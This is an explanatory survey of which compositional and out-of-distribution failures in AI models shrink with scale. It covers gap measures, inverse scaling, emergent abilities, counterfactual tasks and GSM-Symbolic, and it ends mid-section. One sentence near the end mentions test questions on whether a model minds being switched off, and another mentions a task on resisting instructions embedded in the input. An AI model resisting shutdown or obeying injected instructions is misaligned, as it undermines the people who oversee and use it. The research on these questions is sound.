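# Which compositional and out-of-distribution failures shrink with scale and which persist

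## Scale, reasoning training and what counts as a generalization gap

Neural networks do best on new examples that resemble their training data. Accuracy often drops when familiar parts appear in a combination that the training data lacked, or when the conditions change. Researchers have documented many such failures in language and image models. Some have nearly disappeared in newer models, while others have hardly shrunk.

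Progress on these failures is uneven. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of grid puzzles in which the solver infers an unstated rule from a few worked examples. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0% on it in May 2025 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025), and fourteen months later Anthropic's newest model scored 90.4% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). But dual encoders still assign colors to the wrong objects. These models, such as CLIP, turn an image and a caption into one vector each and compare the two. Delisle and Perona (*CompoSET*, 2026) swapped the colors of two objects in a picture and in its caption. On these pairs, 21 of 22 dual encoders matched pictures and captions correctly at most 5.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random scores.

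### New combinations and changed conditions

For decades, researchers usually tested a language model by shuffling a dataset, training on one part and testing on the rest. Scores on such tests rose fast. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, they went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, 2022). But models with excellent scores failed when researchers built the test set differently from the training set. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's score on a familiar version of a task and its score on a version that recombines the parts or changes the conditions. A model that scores 95% on the first and 60% on the second has a gap of 35 points.

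Hupkes and colleagues define compositional generalization as the ability to systematically recombine previously learned elements to map a new input made of those elements to its correct output. For example, someone who knows what "green" and "bicycle" mean understands "green bicycle" without having seen one. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a stricter definition for artificial tasks. Each task applies k functions in a row, drawn from a set of n, and each function transforms a sequence of symbols. With ten functions and three steps, there are 1,000 possible chains. The model trains on one subset of the chains and is tested only on chains outside it. The definition does not require the training chains to include every function, so a model may fail only because it never saw one of the functions in training.

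Out-of-distribution generalization is the wider notion, in which the test data come from different conditions than the training data. For example, a person who learned French from newsreaders may have to follow the same words in a loud bar. Hupkes and colleagues write the joint distribution of the data as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where x is the input and y the right answer. The French example is a covariate shift, because only p(x) changes. In a label shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same, as when someone alters the rules of a card game and the right play for the same hand changes. Both shifts can happen at once.

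Compositional and out-of-distribution failures overlap. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) treats new combinations as one kind of distribution shift. In its image classification example, the training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on both land and water, and the test adds waterbirds on land. The birds and backgrounds are all familiar, but the pairing is new, and a classifier that has learned to identify waterbirds by the water will misclassify the new photographs.

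It is still useful to test composition length and input distribution separately, as *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) does. One set of its experiments asks for longer compositions than training contained. Another keeps the skill the same but has the model build binary search trees, a branching structure for storing sorted items, from data that make the trees more lopsided than the ones it trained on. A model fine-tuned on composed tasks was more accurate than the base model on every input distribution tested, but it could still be less accurate on unfamiliar distributions than on familiar ones.

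### From next-token prediction to reasoning training

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to raise the probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) it gives to the token that actually comes next. The model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. After training only on sentences of the form "A is B", a model often fails to answer "who is B?" with A. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that several research groups attribute this failure, called the reversal curse, to one-directional prediction.

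Nearly all of these models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector. In every layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms each vector. One trip through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces probabilities for a single next token. The number of layers is fixed, which limits the number of sequential operations in a pass, however hard the question is.

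To answer "What is the currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands?" immediately, a model must identify Japan early enough in its layers for later layers to retrieve the yen. Combining facts inside the network without writing any intermediate steps is called latent composition. A chain of thought removes the need to identify Japan in the early layers. The model first writes that Mount Fuji is in Japan, those words become part of its input, and later forward passes need only the second fact. Each written token adds another forward pass that can use the results of earlier ones.

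A model can be prompted to write a chain of thought, for instance with a worked example that includes the reasoning, or trained to write one. Prompting is the older method and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In reasoning training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker compares each final answer with the correct one, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Because the reward depends on the final answer, nobody has to supply the intermediate steps, and over many rounds the model learns to write long chains that help it reach correct answers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists models without this extended reasoning as a separate category, "base LLMs", which answer in a single shot.

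### The separate meanings of scale

The claim that a failure "goes away with scale" can refer to any of five quantities:

- parameter scale, the number of weights in the model;
- training data, the amount and kind of text or images it learned from;
- training compute, the total arithmetic that training consumed;
- reasoning training, which adds a new objective as well as more computation;
- computation per answer, which grows with the length of the chain of thought and the number of attempts.

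A model with more parameters does not necessarily take more compute to train. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the largest member of several model families, including DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and took 546 zettaFLOPs to train, where a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Chinchilla has only 70 billion parameters but took 563 zettaFLOPs, because it trained on more text. A common approximation puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which implies that Chinchilla trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher.

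A reasoning model can use more computation per answer without any change to its weights. Chollet and colleagues report that a preview of o3 scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI test at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at $20,000. Dual encoders output only a similarity score and generate no text, so they cannot improve by reasoning for longer. More parameters, more data or a different training objective can still help them.

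Comparing model generations can show that a failure has shrunk, but usually not why. Developers usually change the size, data and training method together, and seldom publish enough detail to separate their effects. For example, OpenAI presented GPT-4 as reversing a trend in which performance on one task had fallen with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) responded that GPT-4 might not belong to the same series as its predecessors, in which case the results do not lie on one curve.

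Comparing sizes within one family is cleaner because the developer mostly holds the data and the method constant and changes the number of parameters. But the amount of data can still differ between sizes. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. The smallest trained on 40 billion tokens. Applying the approximation above to their compute figure for the largest gives about 780 billion tokens, nearly twenty times as many. Training compute also rises with size unless the developer cuts the data to compensate.

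A third design tests a single model of fixed size at successive points in its training. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) applies this design to twelve multiple-choice tests on which larger models had done worse. This matters in practice because a model that passes a test early in training could fail it later, even as most of its other scores improve.

### The shapes a record can take

When a generalization gap is plotted against any of these quantities, a closing gap narrows toward zero and a flat one barely changes. Inverse scaling means that performance falls as models grow, and U-shaped scaling means that it falls and then rises again in still larger models.

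Much of the evidence on the last two comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which bigger language models do worse. Eleven of its more than eighty entries won prizes. The models in the original evaluation had up to 280 billion parameters. When Wei and colleagues added PaLM, with up to 540 billion, only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six had become U-shaped, and on the other PaLM improved steadily with size. A decline in performance is therefore established only for the sizes tested and may reverse in slightly larger models. Improvement can also reverse. *Inverse Scaling* found one task, resisting instructions embedded in the input, on which performance first improved with size and then got worse.

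Wei and colleagues suggest that performance can fall and then rise with scale when a task contains a distractor task, an easier problem whose answer is wrong for the real one. In one prize task, the model is told to treat numbers as text and then asked for the first digit of "998+109". The right answer is 9, but a model that adds the numbers gets 1107 and answers 1. A small model can neither add the numbers nor follow the instruction, so it guesses. A medium-sized model adds them and scores worse than guessing, while a large enough model may follow the instruction. Wei and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation and did not test it. PaLM was still getting worse at 540 billion parameters on the group of tasks that includes this example, so the later rise had not yet appeared there.

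The shape of the scaling curve also depends on the prompt. With one worked example in the prompt, PaLM's curves on all four remaining inverse-scaling tasks became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included written reasoning, performance on four tasks improved steadily with model size, though on the redefined-numbers task this was partly because the smaller models did worse than before. On a logic task that tests the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P", accuracy became nearly perfect at every size.

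That last result is a reason to look at a curve's level as well as its shape. A flat curve can mean a solved task if accuracy is near 100%, or a persistent failure if it is near chance. An upturn alone can be just as uninformative. On several of the U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest, and on a set of negated questions, the best model still scored close to chance.

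### Natural facts and invented ones

A model that answers "the yen" to the Mount Fuji question without writing any steps may have combined two facts, or it may have learned the association directly from a page on the price of climbing Mount Fuji. A natural-fact test, which uses facts from ordinary training data, cannot easily separate the two because the tester does not control what the model has seen. More generally, Hupkes and colleagues point out that developers of large language models often keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot establish whether a supposedly new test item was new to the model.

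A controlled test uses invented facts, so the answer cannot have come from a web page. The tester makes up a mountain, a country and a currency, states in one training document that the mountain is in the country and in another that the country uses the currency, then asks which currency is used where the mountain is. Invented facts also work for testing the reversal curse. A famous fact probably appears in both orders somewhere in a large body of text, so a model may answer the reversed question correctly by recall. It cannot do so with an invented fact that appears in only one order.

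The two kinds of test can therefore give different results for the same failure, and this becomes more likely as training data expand. A newer model has usually seen more text, including more ready-made combinations of facts. Its score on natural facts can rise even if its ability to combine facts has not changed, while scores on a controlled test would stay flat.

Controlled tests can mislead in the other direction. Real facts usually appear in training data in many phrasings and contexts, but invented ones appear in only a few similar sentences, and this limited exposure may cause some of the failures in these tests. Fully controlled experiments also tend to use small models because, as Hupkes and colleagues point out, training a very large model several times on different datasets is expensive. A common compromise is to fine-tune an already trained model on invented facts. Its original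 training data remain unknown, but they cannot contain facts that were invented later.

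## How to tell whether a gap is shrinking

Suppose an older model scores 60% on the familiar version of a task and 30% on the changed version, while a newer model scores 95% and 85%. Measured in percentage points, the generalization gap has fallen from 30 to 10, but other common measures of the same four scores lead to different conclusions about progress.

| Measure | Calculation | Older model | Newer model |
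|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | familiar score minus changed score | 30 points | 10 points |
| Relative drop | absolute gap divided by familiar score | 50% | about 11% |
| Log-odds gap | familiar log-odds minus changed log-odds | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| Error ratio | changed error rate divided by familiar error rate | 1.75 | 3 |

The absolute gap is the number of extra failures per hundred tasks when conditions change, so it suits someone who has to deal with those failures. The relative drop is the share of the model's successes under familiar conditions that are lost after the change. The error ratio is the failure rate after the change divided by the rate before it, and it matters to users who formed their expectations under familiar conditions. Users who expect the newer model to fail on one task in 20 will see it fail on three in 20, an error ratio of three.

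If a model succeeds with probability p, its log-odds of success are ln(p/(1 − p)). The older model's log-odds gap is therefore ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.30/0.70), or about 1.25. Test designers often assume that the log-odds of a correct answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. On that assumption, the log-odds gap is the difficulty that the change adds. The gap was almost the same for both models, so the newer one is much better at the task as a whole but hardly better at coping with the change.

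Anyone who claims that a gap has closed should say which measure they used. Some failures have their own measures, such as the compositionality gap, which counts only questions whose component questions the model answers correctly.

### Chance, ceilings and all-or-nothing scoring

Gaps also shrink when scores approach either end of the scale. A model that scores 27% and 25% on four-option questions has a gap of only 2 points because it is guessing. One remedy is to rescale each score as (score − chance)/(1 − chance). If the task above had four options, the older model's 60% and 30% would become 47% and 7%, and its relative drop would rise from 50% to 86%.

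Easy items hide differences between models at the top of the scale. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems. On 17.3% of the problems, at least 90% of the models succeeded, and on another 9.8%, at least 90% failed. These problems, more than a quarter of the total, showed almost nothing about which models were better.

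All-or-nothing scoring causes a different distortion, which is central to a dispute over emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives an example in which accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

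Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring rule creates most such jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an L-token answer counts only when every token is right, accuracy is roughly p^L. The formula is approximate because errors are not fully independent. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%.

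The same arithmetic can make a generalization gap widen and then narrow. Suppose the familiar task takes two steps, the changed task takes ten, and the model is equally reliable at every step in both.

| Accuracy per step | Two-step task | Ten-step task | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | 25 points |
| 80% | 64% | 11% | 53 points |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 8 points |

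Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred-item test. When they enlarged the test sets, even the smallest model scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

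In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replied that users often need the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. He had also seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict when exact-match scores would rise. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete training for a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks require a series of correct steps, and before anyone has solved such a task, nobody may know how to divide it into steps whose success is predictable.

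In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests also depends on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong options, and that probability fluctuates with scale. So a smooth rise in the probability of the right answer is not enough to predict the score.

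Some jumps in performance remain under continuous metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same corpus and tested them throughout training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, all three stayed near the 25% chance level until their training loss, a measure of next-token prediction error, fell to about 2.2. Accuracy then rose, as did a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option. Models of different sizes performed similarly at the same loss, so parameter count alone did not determine when accuracy began to rise.

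Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give another reason for jumps. They trained small transformers on addition problems of length up to 35 and tested them at length 40, repeating the training hundreds of times with different random seeds. At many sizes some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The split remained when they used a continuous error measure. Once models were large enough to learn the skill, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model per size can see a jump just because the run at one size happened to fail and the run at the next size happened to succeed.

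In these results, all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but not all. It is therefore better to report partial credit alongside exact accuracy when measuring a generalization gap, because a score of zero on the changed version of a test doesn't prove that nothing is improving.

### Effective robustness

The log-odds gap compares two models under an assumed relation between familiar and changed scores. With many models, a researcher can estimate the relation instead. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 image classifiers built for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. For each changed test set, they fitted a line to the scores of 78 ordinary models, on axes that use log-odds. The line gives β(x), the changed-condition accuracy to expect from a model with familiar accuracy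 x. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = changed accuracy − β(familiar accuracy).

A model on the line has zero effective robustness, even if its absolute gap is smaller than that of weaker models. Suppose the line in the opening example has a slope of 1 and passes through the older model. It then predicts 84.4% for a model with 95% familiar accuracy. The newer model's 85% is only 0.6 points higher, so its general improvement explains almost all of the 20-point fall in the gap.

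Few of the classifiers scored far above the accuracy predicted by the line. The main exceptions among accurate models had trained on much more data than ImageNet, and the three that Taori and colleagues single out beat the prediction by 1.1 to 2.1 points. But a different model, trained on 300 million images, fell slightly below it. A model's effective robustness can also rise while its accuracy falls. On a test of neighboring video frames, models trained to resist tiny malicious pixel changes scored an average of 6.7 points above the prediction. But among ResNet-50 models, those with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than those without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the difference in changed-condition accuracy with and without an intervention.

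In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and found similar lines relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on changed data for satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data. Across 1,060 models trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, accuracy on the familiar test explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version, after a transformation similar to log-odds. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the number of training images moved models along the line but not off it. If that pattern holds for a task, scale improves accuracy on changed data only as much as accuracy on familiar data predicts.

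This relation does not always hold. For tumor detection in tissue samples, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on samples from a new hospital. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models that score better on familiar data do worse after the change.

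Web-scale training data create a more basic difficulty, because the tester no longer knows which version of a test is familiar to the model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that CLIP cut the gap between ImageNet and changed test sets by up to 75%. But CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet specifically. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of web photographs. The CLIP models looked more robust when ImageNet was used as the familiar test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when that test was drawn from YFCC. Each kind of model scored lower on the test that matched the other's training data, which lowered the predicted score used to judge its robustness.

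Models may also have seen the changed version in training. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that models trained on LAION, a web-scale image collection, have already seen the blur and noise that were meant to be new in an older robustness test. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that CLIP's effective robustness on sketches and other stylized images depended on which images its training set contained. Large language models with private training data pose the same problem. Effective robustness is most informative when comparing models with the same known training data.

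### Other reasons a gap can move

Leaked test questions can widen or narrow a gap. If the familiar questions are old and public, a newer model may have memorized them, which raises its score on them and widens the gap. If the changed questions leak, the gap narrows. Flawed questions can also distort the gap, as in image-caption tests where a model can reject the wrong caption without using the picture.

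Test sets also change without notice. Suppose 4% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, so a perfect model scores 96%. If the maintainers correct the key between two evaluations, the gap can shrink by up to 4 points even though no model has improved. A new score can be safely compared with an old published one only if both come from the same version of the test.

Reasoning settings also often differ between the models being compared. An older model may answer at once, while a newer one first writes several thousand tokens. Even the same instruction can favor one model size. Wei notes that small models do worse with chain-of-thought prompting than when answering directly, while large models do much better with it.

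Hakim tested how much a prompt can change the ranking of small and large models. He used 31 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and 1,485 problems from five benchmarks in math, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of the problems, models with at most 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 points. Hakim suspected that the large models made errors because they wrote too much. He gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with an ordinary prompt, a prompt for a brief answer and a prompt for the answer alone. The brief prompt limited math solutions to 50 words and multiple-choice answers to a letter and one sentence.

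| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

Brevity reversed the ranking on two benchmarks. The small models went from leading by 13.1 points to trailing by 7.7 on grade-school math, and from leading by 27.3 points to trailing by 15.9 on science and math exam questions. Their lead on reading comprehension barely changed.

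The reversals are weaker evidence than they look. They are based on 13 and 11 problems that Hakim selected because small models did better on them. Some of those wins were probably luck, so almost any new prompt would have narrowed the lead. On multiple-choice questions, only the brief and answer-only prompts asked for a letter, and the scoring program marked a response wrong if it found no recognizable choice, so part of the large models' gain may come from better formatting. The program also cut off every response at 512 tokens, which penalizes long solutions. Hakim calls the two-thirds reduction in the overall lead an upper bound, because the large models he chose for this experiment had unusually big deficits. The study shows that a ranking by size can depend on the prompt, but it does not show that overlong reasoning caused the original deficit.

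Small samples affect other studies too. If a model gets 30 of 100 items right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 21% to 39%, and a gap between two scores combines the uncertainty of both. For this reason, researchers have disputed whether some of the drops on GSM-Symbolic, a set of reworked school math problems, exceed sampling noise.

### A protocol for measuring the change

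The following design avoids most of these problems and needs only access to the models.

1. Write several hundred new item pairs and keep them private. Each pair contains a familiar version and a changed version, with the same answer format and, unless length is the change under study, the same number of steps. Try them on a few models first and adjust the difficulty until most scores are well away from chance and from 100%.
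2. Fix the items, prompts and scoring program before the main run. Use at least two prompts, one of which asks for brevity, and set a generous output limit. Count the responses that hit the limit or contain no readable answer.
3. Test several sizes from one family to see what parameter scale does, and successive generations from one developer to see whether newer products have improved.
4. Run each model with reasoning on and off where the developer allows it, and record the number of tokens per answer. Compare like with like.
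5. Report both raw scores, the four gap measures and, where possible, partial credit. Put a confidence interval on the change in the gap between models.

To calculate that interval, record four results for every pair, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one: each model's result on the familiar version and on the changed version. If F and C are the average familiar and changed scores, the change in the absolute gap is

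Δ = (F_new − C_new) − (F_old − C_old).

In the opening example, Δ is −20 points. You can find a 95% interval for it by resampling the original N pairs. Each new sample consists of N pairs drawn at random with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. Each draw takes all four results of a pair, because a hard item tends to lower all of them and separate draws would lose that connection. Calculating Δ for 10,000 such samples gives 10,000 values, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the interval. If one original question has several variants, the unit to draw is the question with all its variants.

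The width of the interval depends heavily on the number of pairs. In the opening example, the gap falls from 30 points to 10. If the four results in a pair were unrelated, 50 pairs would give an interval of about −42 to +2 points for that change, so even a fall this large could be noise. With 200 pairs, the interval would be about −31 to −9, which excludes zero.

The same resampling works for the other measures. With 200 pairs, the interval for the change in the log-odds gap would be roughly −0.9 to +0.8. The interval is this wide because a score near 100% leaves only a few errors to count, so the estimate of almost no change is compatible with a large fall or a large rise. Showing that the added difficulty has stayed the same takes far more items than showing that the absolute gap has fallen.

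The interval accounts for the choice of items but not for random variation between training runs. Zhao and colleagues found that one run can show a failure that another run of the same size doesn't, and outsiders can usually test only the released run. So before attributing a smaller gap to size, a tester should look for the same pattern in several model families.

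## Familiar tasks with changed rules or wording

A language model that adds two-digit numbers correctly may have learned a general procedure for addition, or one that works only in base 10, the base used in nearly all its training text. Both procedures give the right answer to ordinary test questions, so those questions can't show which one the model learned. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) distinguished general procedures from narrow ones by changing a rule in each of 11 familiar tasks.

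### The same task under a different rule

Wu and colleagues write a task as a function f_w that maps an input x to an output under conditions w. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the base. The two tasks in each test pair use the same reasoning procedure under different conditions w.

In the base-9 sum 27 + 35, the right-hand column adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. The left-hand column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. A model that still carries at ten, as in base 10, writes 2 in the right-hand column and gets 62, which looks just as plausible. Converting to base 10 confirms 63: 25 + 32 = 57, which is six nines and three. Carrying at ten still gives the right answer for a sum like 23 + 34, where neither column reaches nine and the answer is 57 in both bases.

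A model might also fail because it ignored or misunderstood the instruction. To check, Wu and colleagues asked each model a much simpler question that also depends on the changed rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next (after 28 comes 30). GPT-4 got 90% of these right but only 38.6% of the additions. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on six of the tasks when the prompt told it to think step by step.

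| Task | Changed rule | Familiar version | Changed version | Simple check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out a Python program's result | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | The numbers on the cards must be mixed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
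| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |

Half the chess openings were legal, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-4 did barely better than that on the altered game, even though it always identified the pieces' starting positions correctly. The other three models, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all scored below 10% on base-9 addition.

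In arithmetic, how common a base is seems to matter more than how close it is to base 10. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, both of which programmers use, but 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Part of the gap may still come from added difficulty. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and someone transposing a melody may take the extra step of recalling it in the original key first.

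But with 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Much of the original gap therefore came from GPT-4 failing to apply a procedure it could carry out.

### Rare tasks and improbable answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) links failures like these to next-word prediction. A model that learned by predicting text should do better on tasks that are common in that text. It should also do better when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, even if the task has a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on how likely the answer is.

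A shift cipher can test both predictions. It moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png". Shifts of 13 are common online and shifts of 12 are rare, though the procedure is the same. The test can also vary whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or a strange one. A model that is unsure of a letter can often guess it from the rest of an ordinary sentence, but in a strange sentence, guessing this way may lead it to replace the right word with a more likely one.

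In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained for reasoning, using five pairs of common and rare tasks. Five earlier models had done much better on the common version of at least some pairs, but o1-preview did about equally well on both versions. For example, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% when using the second letter.

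Scores this high can hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder and found a gap in both. For sorting, they used words that all began with "i", which forces the model to compare later letters. On these lists, o1-preview was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers with less probable messages, it was better at shifts of 13 than at shifts of 12.

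The answer's probability still affected performance, even on the original items. On shift ciphers, o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable messages but only 47% of the least probable. It also wrote longer chains of thought for improbable answers in all four tasks McCoy and colleagues used to test this effect. For ciphers and acronyms, it used far more tokens on the rare version of the task even where its accuracy was nearly the same. Some of the difficulty therefore led to extra computation instead of errors, which a tester who records only accuracy would miss.

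McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Writing a chain of thought is text prediction, so each step may be biased toward likely words. The model may also favor chains that end in a plausible answer. They could not check either idea because OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought from users.

Song and colleagues describe a similar development in tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe. Newer models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard tests, but simple changes to the questions can still make their reasoning fail.

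### Reworded school math problems

GSM8K is a widely used collection of more than 8,000 grade-school math problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. For a harder set, they added two clauses that change the calculation, such as another price tier and a discount on a phone bill.

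Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, including these six:

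| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | 53.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

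Changing only the names and numbers in the questions lowered the scores of 22 of the 25 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally, and that some of the original questions may have leaked into that data.

The statistical objection concerns these smaller drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 scores on the new versions with the original score as if the original were exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) points out that the original score is also an estimate, based on only 100 questions. For example, Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the original questions and 82.1% on the new versions. The 95% margin of error on the original score is about 6.4 points, so the 5.9-point drop could be due to chance.

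Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under those assumptions, but they reject them. They argue that a model that understands a question should solve it regardless of the names in it. Gemma2-9B sometimes failed renamed versions of questions it had answered correctly. This inconsistency is a weakness, but it can occur without any fall in average accuracy, so it does not establish a generalization gap.

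*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reanalyzed 20 open-weight models while allowing for differences in difficulty between questions. It found that the drops were often statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves report that the new versions have more three-digit answers. Gemma2-9B got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, that difference lowers accuracy by about 2.3 points, more than a quarter of the model's 7.9-point drop.

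Neither objection explains the GSM-NoOp results. The six models in the table scored between 15 and 63 points lower on problems containing an irrelevant clause than on problems with new names and numbers. Ambiguous wording may explain some of these losses. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful person might also subtract the donated items. Ambiguity does not explain other errors. In a problem that gives current prices and asks what a customer should pay now, o1-preview applied a 10% reduction because prices had been lower the year before.

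### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models make more errors when they reason for longer. They tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in two ways. In the first, they asked for more or less reasoning. In the second, they did not specify a length, sampled five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

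Gema and colleagues partly retested the irrelevant-clause problem with GSM-IC, a 2023 dataset that also adds irrelevant information to grade-school math questions. The reasoning models kept high accuracy on GSM-IC and on the original GSM8K, however long they reasoned. Because the old distractors had largely stopped lowering accuracy, Gema and colleagues wrote new ones.

In the simplest new task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, then up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of Python code, and finally the question of how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. In other tasks, the model has to predict students' grades from their habits or solve logic puzzles, for instance by working out from clues who lives in which house. The remaining tasks are questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model minds being switched off.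 These questions have no familiar version to compare with, and most showed little or no clear trend.

The models failed in different ways:

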